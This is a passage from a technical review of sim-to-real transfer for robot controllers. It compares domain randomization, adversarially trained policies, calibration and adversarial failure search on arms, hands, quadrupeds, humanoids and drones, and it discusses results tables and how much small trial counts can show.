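| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomization had the lowest cost in the worst mass combination, which its training ranges covered, and the highest cost under the force, which was absent from its training. RARL was slightly worse than plain training on unseen masses. The PR-MDP's high cost in the standard simulator is consistent with the failure Tessler and colleagues reported on the same kind of task. But results varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation of the ratio method's cost in its worst mass combination was about 20, larger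 than the cost itself.

On the double pendulum, which is much harder to balance, the ratio method was trained only with the usual masses but still had a lower cost than domain randomization in eight of nine mass combinations, all within domain randomization's training ranges. It did badly in the ninth, where the lower link had half its usual mass and the upper link had twice its usual mass, with a cost of 6.17 against 1.65 for the PR-MDP. Not all of the ratio method's advantage comes from robustness to mass, because it was already about 13 times better than domain randomization in the unaltered simulator, and a policy that balances the pendulum more reliably will usually tolerate some extra weight.

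Lee and Lee also trained controllers against random sideways forces, without a learned adversary. These controllers had the lowest cost of all the rival methods in most double-pendulum tests. Averaged over the nine mass combinations, their cost was 1.28 against 0.89 for the ratio method, a difference that could be due to variation between runs. On the single pendulum, the same training gave the highest worst-mass cost of all. Training on random forces can therefore carry over to changes in mass, but the table is not enough to predict when it will.

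Performance can also drop sharply just beyond the trained range. In training, the ratio method's adversary could push the double pendulum with a force of up to 5. With the resulting controller, the pendulum fell in 8 percent of episodes under a constant force of 4 and in 78 percent under a force of 6. With the competing controllers, it fell in 87 to 100 percent of episodes under a force of 6.

### Limiting how far the adversary can move the dynamics

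Kim and Sreenath use an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next states. They limit the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution of next states in training, $V$ the value of the next state, and $\epsilon$ the limit. The worst expected value then has an equivalent form with a single unknown number $\eta$:

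$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

If the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the expected value is 90. A limit of 0.044 lets the adversary raise the probability of the state worth 0 to 0.2, which lowers the expected value to 80. A limit of 0.154 lets it raise that probability to 0.3, which lowers the expected value to 70. The method trains a small network to predict $\eta$ for each state and action instead of searching through distributions.

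A single deterministic simulator gives the adversary no probabilities to change, so Kim and Sreenath draw next states from a group of simulators with different parameters. A second KL limit controls how much extra weight can go to the simulators that are hardest for the current policy. The adversary can only reweight outcomes that these simulators produce, so the theory doesn't cover parameters far outside the training range.

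One study varied a simulated walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value. Training had covered 0.8 to 1.2 times. Outside the trained range, plain PPO's performance collapsed, while domain randomization's declined more slowly. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was overcautious. The study's own method declined only modestly. Friction above the standard value made no difference to the walker, so the friction test was less demanding than it looks.

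The next task was to fly a quadrotor along a set path with a payload hanging from a cable. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 meters. The out-of-range test doubled both, to 0.5 kg and 1 meter, and also doubled the range of random forces and torques. The table gives the payload's average tracking error in centimeters, counting only episodes without a crash.

| Training | Crashes out of range | Error out of range | Error in range |
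|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Plain PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

All the methods were within 1.6 centimeters of each other in range, so an engineer could have learned little from the in-range test alone about which policy to trust with a heavier load. The crash rate comparison is less certain. Kim and Sreenath write that the rates are based on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 percent, so the number of trials is unclear. If there were 20, a policy with no crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14 percent.

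Larger changes can also make a task harder for every policy. A cable twice as long would probably increase the error of even a policy trained for it. The relevant measure is therefore the transfer loss, which a tester can estimate by training a specialist in each test simulator. Packer and colleagues trained and tested policies on their extreme version, but their summary scores exclude those results.

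### Errors that both simulators share

In all these experiments, the test simulator uses nearly the same equations as the training simulator, with different parameter values. The tests can show which of two methods copes better with a wrong mass and how quickly performance falls as the mass moves away from the trained range, but not how either method copes with a bending frame if both simulators treat the frame as rigid.

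Training and test simulations share the same equations, which particularly favors policies trained against forces and tested with added mass, because in a rigid-body simulator an extra mass acts exactly like a force. An error in how the simulator models contact may not resemble any disturbance that the adversary could apply. A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success. If a robot falls over when its simulated torso is 20 percent heavier, an engineer has little reason to expect the same policy to handle that load in reality.

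Hamed and colleagues propose testing policies in a second simulator that implements the same tasks independently. This would expose a policy that exploits the quirks of one physics engine, but it would not reveal errors common to both engines.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, instead try to widen the range of dynamics the simulator can represent when training a humanoid robot to walk. They show that randomizing a parameter has the same effect on a robot's motion as adding a force that depends on its state, and that the simulator's equations fix the form of that force. For example, if the motor model has no term for friction that drops as a joint starts to move, no choice of parameters will produce that effect. They therefore replace the randomized parameters with a small neural network that adds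 limited joint torques at each step, based on the robot's state. Unlike an adversary, the network doesn't learn to harm the policy. Its weights are drawn at random for each episode, so the policy trains against a different unknown error each time.

They report that the resulting policies were more robust than those from existing methods on unfamiliar friction, rough ground and altered dynamics, both in simulation and on the robot. The method still cannot fully reproduce some dynamics. In a gear with hysteresis, for example, the torque depends on how the joint moved earlier, so a function of the current state can only partly imitate it.

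## Robot experiments that compare training with and without randomization

Several research groups have each run policies trained with and without randomization on the same robot. In most comparisons, the policies trained without it did badly. The main exceptions are a walking quadruped and a cart that balances a pole, and in both cases the simulator was already accurate.

### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues tested their policies on a Fetch robot arm. A trial was a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of its target. The researchers did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently in response to the same commands. The simulated success rates below are for random parameter values.

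| Policy | Training | Success in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | One simulator | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| No memory | Randomized | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Last eight states and actions | Randomized | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Recurrent | Randomized | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The first two policies differ only in randomization. If randomization had no effect, a gap as large as 0 of 10 successes against 8 of 12 would occur less than once in 500 experiments. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, since a gap as large as 8 of 12 against 25 of 28 would occur about one time in six if memory had no effect. Peng and colleagues trained no recurrent policy without randomization, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of memory without randomization.

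Recurrent policies succeeded less often when one parameter was held fixed during training. They succeeded in 5 of 17 trials when the time between actions didn't vary, 3 of 12 without simulated sensor noise, 13 of 27 with the puck's friction fixed, and 14 of 22 with the masses of the arm's links fixed. Timing and noise therefore mattered more than mass. The fully randomized policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time with a bag of chips stuck under the puck, a condition that was not simulated in training.

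### Turning a block in a robot hand

OpenAI ran a harder test in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row. The researchers trained five policies, each with a different group of randomizations left out, and gave each one ten trials. They interleaved the trials so that any change in the hand's condition would affect all five policies.

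| Left out of training | Median rotations | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| All randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The "unmodeled effects" were play in the motors, delayed and noisy commands, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block. Leaving them out hurt performance as much as leaving out the random physical parameters. Leaving out sensor noise made little difference because the motion-capture system was very precise. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

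A policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single simulator, but about 100 years to reach the same level with full randomization. The fully randomized policy still did much worse on the hand than in simulation, with a median of 13 compared with 50.

The researchers also compared networks with and without memory on the hand. The recurrent policy had a median of 13, and two memoryless versions had 3.5 and 3. But they ran these tests at different times, and breakage and repairs kept changing the hand. When OpenAI reran the recurrent policy for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, its mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0, a drop as large as the apparent benefit of memory. It probably fell because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

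### Hand-set and automatic ranges

The 2019 study used the block task again to compare the manually set ranges of 2018 with automatic randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Each policy had ten trials on the robot hand. The table gives mean rotations with standard errors.

| Ranges | Training time | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
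| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic, longest run | Months, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The first and fourth policies had the same training time and settings, so the difference between 2.7 and 13.3 comes from the ranges. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation, partly because the simulated tests used the ranges on which it had trained. However, OpenAI had tuned those ranges to the hand as it was in 2018 and did not retune them. The result shows that automatic ranges can cope with outdated calibration, but not that they beat ranges tuned to the current hardware, since the hand-tuned policy averaged 18.8 in 2018. The three shorter automatic runs are snapshots of a single run, so wider ranges always go with longer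 training.

For the Rubik's cube, the hand applied a fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving it from that scramble. The full sequence had 43 steps, with 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Reaching 22 steps counted as completing half the sequence. Each policy again had ten trials.

| Ranges | Mean steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
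| Set by hand | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, same training time | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, long run | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, longest run | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, longest run, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With equal training, neither method got halfway in any trial, so the well-known result depended on both automatic ranges and months of extra training. The two longest runs had almost equally wide ranges. Their means differ by 9 steps, but the standard error of that difference is 6.5, so chance could explain it.

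Randomizing images had a much larger effect. OpenAI trained the network that estimates the cube's pose from camera images with and without random colors, lighting and other changes. Without them, its average orientation error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With them, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

### A quadruped that needed no randomization

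The strongest challenge came from Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. They trained a four-legged Laikago robot to trot and pace (a gait that moves both legs on one side together) in a single simulator. The policies worked on the real robot without further training. The robot carried an extra 10 kg while trotting and 8 kg while pacing, and coped with control delays of up to 16 milliseconds in both gaits. Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait in these trials to avoid damaging the robot.

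Earlier work on the same model of robot had needed adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were soft, pulling each leg only weakly toward its target angle. Pacing policies without the velocity estimate couldn't control sideways drift and often fell. Trotting policies with joints four times as stiff were sensitive to the exact moment a foot touched the ground and also failed.

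Xie and colleagues then tried to fix both designs with randomization. They varied mass by 20 percent, inertia by 50 percent, joint stiffness, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The policies still failed on the robot. In simulation, the randomized pacing policies tolerated longer delays (38 milliseconds instead of 12) but only half as much extra weight, although mass was one of the randomized parameters. They conclude that randomization can be neither necessary nor sufficient.

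With a good design, randomization also lowered the real robot's top trotting speed, from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. Randomizing only the delay raised the longest delay a policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. But the robot's own delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need that protection. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause problems in simulation tests. They expect the reality gap to be larger for running and jumping.

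### Random forces instead of random parameters

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared several methods on a Sawyer robot arm. The tasks were reaching a point, pushing a block-shaped puck to a target, and tilting a cardboard plate so that an object slid to a marked spot. They first fitted the simulated arm's controller gains and joint friction to recordings of the real one. They then trained one group of policies on that fixed simulator, a second with randomized parameters (56 for reaching and 67 for pushing), and a third on the fixed simulator with random forces at every step. Reaching and pushing had three targets each and sliding had one, with seven trials per target. The table shows results for the policies without memory.

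| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 |

The policy trained with random forces did best in every task, and the engineer had to set only 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours instead of several days. Its lead in pushing is too large to attribute to chance, but its lead in reaching could be due to chance. These trials covered only three targets, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent trials would. The policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55 percent of simulated pushing trials, against 100 percent for the policy trained with random forces. The random-parameter policy therefore did worse on the robot partly because it had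 not mastered the training task, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Valassakis and colleagues found that no method was clearly best overall, partly because random forces did not always give the highest returns. In the sliding task, the arm trained with random parameters never dropped the object but never reached the target. With random forces, it succeeded once and dropped the object in four of seven trials.

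Memory gave little or no benefit on this robot. Among policies trained with random parameters, a recurrent policy reached the target in 3 of 21 trials, and one without memory reached it in 13. Valassakis and colleagues suspect that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short to learn the dynamics. Peng and colleagues' trials also lasted about eight seconds, but their policy made 200 decisions in that time, compared with 80 for Valassakis and colleagues' policy. Two methods that explicitly estimated the dynamics during the trial also did badly, in part because different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion.

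### How wide the ranges should be

The best evidence on how much to randomize comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers flew two sizes of racing quadcopter around a course of gates, using networks trained with different amounts of parameter randomization. Each network made three 12-second flights, the first with a full battery and the last with a nearly empty one. The reward rose as randomization fell from 30 to 10 percent, but at 0 percent the drone no longer passed through the gates.

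As randomization decreased, the gap between simulated and real reward grew, even while real reward rose. An engineer who chose the network with the smallest gap would therefore have picked a slower drone. The best setting tested was next to one that failed completely, so without test flights, an engineer would have good reason to accept some loss of speed for a wider randomization range.

Xu and Tran found a similarly narrow window on a cart with a pole. Their balancing policy, trained on a single accurate simulator, worked on the real cart and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. Swinging the pole up from below was harder. The first policy trained for it, also without randomization, switched the motor back and forth so violently that it broke a wheel in under two seconds. Xu and Tran added a filter to smooth the commands and trained again with different ranges:

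- Without randomization, the policy failed on the cart.
- With all physical parameters varying by up to 10 percent, it failed.
- With four parameters varying by up to 10 percent, it failed.
- With three motor parameters varying by up to 5 percent, it succeeded.

The failures on the robot were hard to predict from simulation. Under the strongest simulated disturbances, unrandomized policies still got the pole near upright in more than 80 of 100 episodes, the best policies with 10 percent variation in 88, and the successful policy in all 100. Xu and Tran had no policy that differed from the successful one only in lacking randomization, and the failed policies differed from it in more than one setting. They treat the result as evidence from a limited set of tests.

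The newest of these comparisons, by Yonezawa and colleagues, is the only one to test several independently trained policies per method on the hardware. Their test bench imitates a car's powertrain, including the gap between gear teeth (backlash) that makes the parts collide when the driving force changes. For randomization, they varied six physical parameters by 50 percent in either direction during training. They ran five policies of each kind on the bench without further tuning. The table gives the average tracking error (lower is better) for two driving signals, one per column.

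| Controller | Normal backlash | Backlash 50 percent larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Randomized policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Both combined | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The conventional controller, designed for a simplified model with no backlash, beat the randomized policy in both tests. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to randomization ranges that were too wide and partly to effects missing from the simulator, such as extra friction in the motor. They didn't train a policy without randomization, so the tests don't show how much of the weak result came from randomization and how much from other weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Combining the two controllers clearly improved performance with normal backlash, but by only about 2 percent with larger backlash.

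Different kinds of randomization can also have overlapping effects. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop quadrotor tests, which connect real hardware to a simulation. Training applied random forces and randomly varied the drone's response to commands and its measured control delays. Removing any one of the three hardly affected the policies trained by reinforcement learning, but it could harm the student policies that copied them. Varying the delays made no significant difference when the other two were present. Removing one kind at a time doesn't show what would happen with all three removed.

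Randomizing starting conditions can matter as much as randomizing physics. In *SILO* (2026), a robot threading a cable along a route succeeded in 5 of 20 trials when training did not vary the cable's position, 5 with 10 cm of variation, 8 with 20 cm and 15 with 40 cm, the widest range tested.

*AffordSim* (2026) reports a limit in a different task, placing a banana on a plate. Its best policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials when the object's position was fixed in training. When the position varied in training, the policy succeeded in 3 trials with a 10 cm range, 5 with 20 cm and 4 with 30 cm. The robot tests used a 10 cm range. The wider training ranges also used more demonstrations, up to 2,700 instead of 300, so the gain may not come from the range alone.

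### Ranges fitted to real data

Fitting ranges to measurements should avoid the guesswork, but the most direct comparison of fitting methods took place in simulation. In *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022) used a second simulator in place of the robot. They compared four methods on the hopper, half-cheetah, walker and humanoid, with at most 1,000 recorded steps, or about ten seconds of movement. The baseline was the average performance of ten policies trained on uniform ranges with randomly chosen limits. Some tests added sensor noise, and others fixed several parameters at values 20 percent too low, which the methods could not adjust.

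Two of the methods are online, meaning they collect new data with each intermediate policy. SimOpt solved all four tasks within five short runs when the simulators differed only in the parameters it could adjust. It struggled on the humanoid when other parameters were wrong, because a bad intermediate policy collected poor data for the next fit. BayRn, the other online method, searches directly for ranges that give a high return on the target system. It failed on tasks with eight or more parameters but was the best method on the hopper when some parameters were wrong.

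The other two methods work offline from a fixed recording. DROID replays the recorded actions from the start, so one early difference can make the simulated walker fall and spoil the rest of the comparison. DROPO resets the simulator to the recorded state along the way, which requires measuring the full state of the real robot. DROPO did best overall and often needed only one run of 200 steps, though it took more tuning and computation.

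DROID's fitted ranges also shrank to almost zero width. Fickinger and colleagues proved that this should happen with unlimited data, but DROID used only ten seconds. Its ranges shrank because the search algorithm narrowed them once it had settled on a solution, so a narrow fitted range does not always mean that the data have determined the parameters precisely.

Recent robot projects use a simpler combination, measuring what they can and randomizing around those measurements. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes driving each joint of an arm and hand with smooth back-and-forth commands and adjusting the simulated joint's stiffness and damping until its motion matched the real joint's. Training then used wider random ranges for the objects in the hand than for the robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar method, with measured friction,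 rotor inertia and delay. Neither project compared the fitted ranges with uniform ones on the robot, so they are evidence that the approach is common, but not that it works better.

### When accurate calibration is enough

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the unrandomized policies were trained in simulators of very different accuracy. Peng and colleagues had barely calibrated theirs, so their experiment shows that randomization can replace calibration. Xie and colleagues knew the mass of the robot's body to within about 5 percent and its delay to within a few milliseconds. Their unrandomized policy tolerated errors several times larger than these, so randomization could do little to improve it.

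This suggests that an engineer can test whether randomization is worthwhile before running a policy on the robot. The engineer trains a policy without randomization, finds in simulation how large an error in each parameter it tolerates, and compares that with the likely measurement error. If the tolerance is much larger than the measurement error for every parameter, randomization will probably reduce performance and bring little benefit. The tolerance is more likely to be large enough for balancing a pole near upright than for swinging it up with abrupt changes of direction, and for flying a drone slowly than for racing it near its limits.

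The test covers only effects that are in the simulator. Valassakis and colleagues had fitted their simulated arm to the real one, and reaching involved no contact with any object, yet the policy trained without randomization succeeded in only 4 of 21 trials. Their fixed simulator had no delays or sensor noise. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped most when training left out variation in timing and noise, and OpenAI's "unmodeled effects" included delayed and noisy commands. Calibrating the masses and joints but not the timing is therefore unlikely to be enough. Some error also remains after careful tuning. In *SILO*, the simulated controller was still off by an average of half a degree per joint.

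Calibration also goes out of date as batteries drain and parts wear. OpenAI's hand had changed substantially after a year of repairs. *Phys2Real* (2025) objects that system identification gives a fixed model that can't adapt. An engineer can reduce the problem by measuring the robot, then randomizing modestly around the measured values, with wider ranges for whatever is hard to measure or likely to change. The drone and cart results support modest ranges, though neither study compared them with ranges fitted by an algorithm.

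### What ten trials can show

Most of these experiments gave each policy between 7 and 28 trials, which is enough to detect a collapse in success rate. A policy that fails all of ten independent trials probably has a true success rate below 26 percent, and one that succeeds in all ten probably has a rate above 74 percent. The finding that policies trained in an uncalibrated simulator often fail completely is therefore solid, and experiments on several robots have reproduced it.

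Ten trials are too few to rank two policies that both work. OpenAI's best cube policy completed 2 of its 10 full scrambles, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. In *AffordSim*, the results for the 20 cm and 30 cm ranges differ by one trial with a banana. Experimenters would need about 95 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 40 and 60 percent. None of these studies ran that many, so the evidence on how wide a range should be, or how much randomizing a particular parameter helps, is much weaker than the evidence that some randomization can help.

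Running more trials of the same policy doesn't show how much the result depends on chance in training. OpenAI trained one policy for each row of its block ablation. In Yonezawa and colleagues' bench tests, the five policies of each kind performed almost identically, with a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the average error or less. But in one of their simulated tests with extreme parameter values, the standard deviation among the randomized policies was almost 40 percent of the average. Policies that perform similarly on a robot in mild conditions may therefore differ greatly in harsher ones.

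## Robot experiments with adversarially trained policies

Far fewer robot experiments test adversarial training than domain randomization. The hardware evidence comes mainly from six studies, only one of which ran adversarially trained and domain-randomized policies on the same robot and reported success rates for both. Much of the recent work tests policies only in simulation. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) tested its controller on a simulated Crazyflie drone in simulated wind. Kim and Sreenath also tested only simulated systems, as did Lee and Lee.

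Domain randomization remains the usual way to prepare a policy for hardware. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes policies trained this way running on a quadruped and three models of humanoid robot. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), an adversary selected training tasks, but the researchers relied on random sensor noise, delays and pushes to prepare their quadruped for grass and loose dirt. Studies of legged robots often add an adversary to training that already randomizes the physics, so they measure only the adversary's gain over randomization alone.

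### A second arm that snatches the object

In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a two-armed Baxter robot to grasp objects it saw through a camera, using the physical robot rather than a simulator. After one arm picked up an object, an adversary tried to dislodge it. The first adversary shook the arm, choosing from 15 combinations of gripper position and direction. The second used the other arm to snatch the object, choosing from 36 possible grips.

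The adversary gave the robot a better training signal. A force sensor in the gripper registers a success whenever the gripper holds something, even if the object is about to slip out. Pinto and colleagues instead scored each successful grasp as $1-\alpha p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the adversary's best attack would dislodge the object and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\alpha=1$, a grasp that the adversary would break 30 percent of the time scores 0.7.

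The baseline policy trained on 56,000 grasps without an adversary. The adversarial policy trained on about 51,000 grasps, the last 11,000 of them against adversaries. The test used ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries each. At a grip force of 7 newtons, the same as in the adversarial training, the baseline lifted the object in 47 percent of tries. The adversarial policy succeeded in 58 percent after training against shaking and 65 percent after training against both shaking and snatching. At the full force of 35 newtons, with rubber grips and a more thorough search of the camera image, the success rates were 68 percent for the baseline, 80 percent after training against shaking, and 82 percent after training against both.

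These gains are probably too large to be chance, although ten tries with the same object aren't independent. They also varied by object. At full force, the final policy did better than the baseline on five objects and equally well on four, but on a hand tool it succeeded in 6 of 10 tries, while the baseline succeeded in all 10. Nothing shook or snatched the objects during the test, so the experiment shows that training against the adversary improved the grasps, but it doesn't measure how well they resist disturbances. It also provides no evidence about the reality gap, because the policy never trained in a simulator.

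### Disturbed joint commands

In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) transferred policies from simulation to a real robot claw, which had to turn a three-armed object by 180 degrees. During training in simulation, an adversary added a disturbance to every joint command, up to 60 percent of the largest command the policy could give. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, SAC, without an adversary.

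They ran both policies on the real claw without further training and injected disturbances into its joint commands. Some disturbances were random, and the others came from the adversary trained in simulation. The table gives success rates over 50 trials and expresses the largest possible disturbance as a fraction of the largest command.

| Disturbance on the robot | Training | None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
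|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | With adversary | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random | Without adversary | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Learned | With adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Learned | Without adversary | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial training clearly helped against full-size random disturbances and half-size learned ones. It gave almost no protection against learned disturbances at 0.8, not far above the training limit of 0.6. The test used the same adversary that the policy had trained against, and a newly trained one might have reduced performance more.

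Both policies succeeded in every undisturbed trial, so ordinary training was enough for transfer from simulation to the robot on this task. The experiment did not include a policy trained with random joint disturbances, which are a form of randomization and need no second learner. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the adversary and how much from training with any disturbance.

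### Adversaries for walking robots

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024), Long, Yu and colleagues trained quadrupeds against a network that pushed on the robot's trunk with up to 100 newtons. As in H-infinity control, the network was penalized for the force it used, and a constraint on the policy limited how much its performance dropped per unit of force. In simulation, the policy trained without this constraint fell immediately under continuous random pushes. Every policy was also trained with random friction, motor strength, joint stiffness and control delay.

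A Unitree Aliengo robot running the trained policy crossed stairs, slopes and slippery surfaces while people kicked it and pulled on its trunk and legs. A smaller Unitree A1 walked on its hind legs and withstood pushes and collisions with heavy objects. But Long and colleagues report no trial counts for the robots, and they used only simulation to compare their policy with one trained on random pushes. The demonstrations show that a policy trained this way can work on a robot, but randomized physics might have been enough without adversarial training.

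The best comparison of adversarial training with domain randomization is *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a Unitree G1 humanoid against an adversary that could falsify its sensor readings and terrain map, change its commands, and alter the stiffness and torque of its joints. The adversary had the same kinds of perturbation and the same limits as domain randomization, so the main difference was whether the perturbations were sampled at random or chosen by a learned adversary.

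The adversary also chose at each step whether to attack, and received a fixed penalty for each attack. It therefore attacked mainly when the robot was vulnerable, such as just before climbing stairs, and rarely on flat ground. In simulation, training against an adversary that attacked at every step made the policy too cautious, and it performed worse than one trained with domain randomization when nothing disturbed the robot.

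The table gives success rates on real terrain, with 20 trials per policy on each surface. The slopes were 30 degrees and the stairs 16 cm high.

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Selective adversary | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

In total, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and the randomized policy in 64. Among the individual terrains, only the differences on slopes and stairs are too large to attribute to chance. Many of the randomized policy's falls happened where two surfaces met, at ridges too thin for the robot's laser scanner to detect reliably. When the scanner misses a ridge, the terrain map is wrong, and the adversary had created errors of that kind during training. In a second test, the robot had to imitate a 48-second dance. It lost its balance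 after 26 seconds with the randomized policy and finished the dance with the adversarially trained one.

This result is stronger than most of the simulated evidence for adversarial training, in which RARL often did worse than domain randomization. It doesn't vindicate RARL, though, because RARL's adversary pushes at every step without penalty. Adversarial training also started from a pretrained policy, so some of the gain may come from extra training if the randomized policy had less. The trials compare two finished policies, so they don't show how much the gap would vary across repeated training runs.

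### Searching for failures before deployment

Engineers can also train a new adversary against a frozen controller in simulation to find its failures before deployment. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple controller for walking on flat ground, trained without random pushes. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons never made the robot fall in 1,000 simulated trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. The robot stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average against these three, and for 1.4 seconds against an adversary slowed down to make the contest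 fair. A similar controller trained with random pushes was harder to topple, but a learned adversary still toppled it.

The second target was much harder. It was a controller that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves, and its training included randomization. The adversary could change three things:

- the walking command, by up to 0.5 meters per second
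- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- the force on each foot, by up to 15 newtons

In simulation, the robot stayed upright under each kind of attack alone but fell under any two combined. Testing one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have missed these failures.

The adversary's reward also mattered. Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary mainly for making the robot fall, and less for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints. When they instead gave the adversary the negative of the agent's reward, as RARL does, it could not make the robot fall. The walking reward includes many penalties, for example for poor speed tracking and high torque, and these stop accumulating when the robot falls. The adversary can therefore lower the return more by making the robot walk badly than by knocking it over.

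Nobody can reproduce the simulated foot forces exactly on hardware, so the attack on the real ANYmal used only false commands and orientation errors. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack destabilized the robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and the researchers stopped it just before the robot hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and on hardware. The simulation had therefore predicted the weakness and roughly how large an error would expose it.

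When the robot walked indoors, its orientation estimate was at times off by almost 3 degrees, so errors of this size are realistic. In the field, however, they would have to occur in a harmful sequence while the user gave harmful commands. The experiment shows that the failure can happen on a real robot, but not how often it would.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail, rather than forces. It starts with an object that a robot arm handles well, such as a USB plug or a bottle, and deforms it slightly in many ways. It runs the frozen policy on each version in simulation, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, deforms those further, and repeats. On a real arm, the shapes it found reduced success from 90 percent to as little as 22.5 percent. For example, the altered bottle slipped out of the gripper,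 and the altered plug rotated when it touched the socket.

### Retraining on the failures

Once an adversary has found a weakness, engineers can continue training the policy against it. Shi and colleagues did this with the competition controller, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5 percent of episodes. They kept the share low because an adversary that topples the robot too often makes the policy overcautious. The other episodes still used domain randomization, so the comparison with the original controller measures the adversary's effect.

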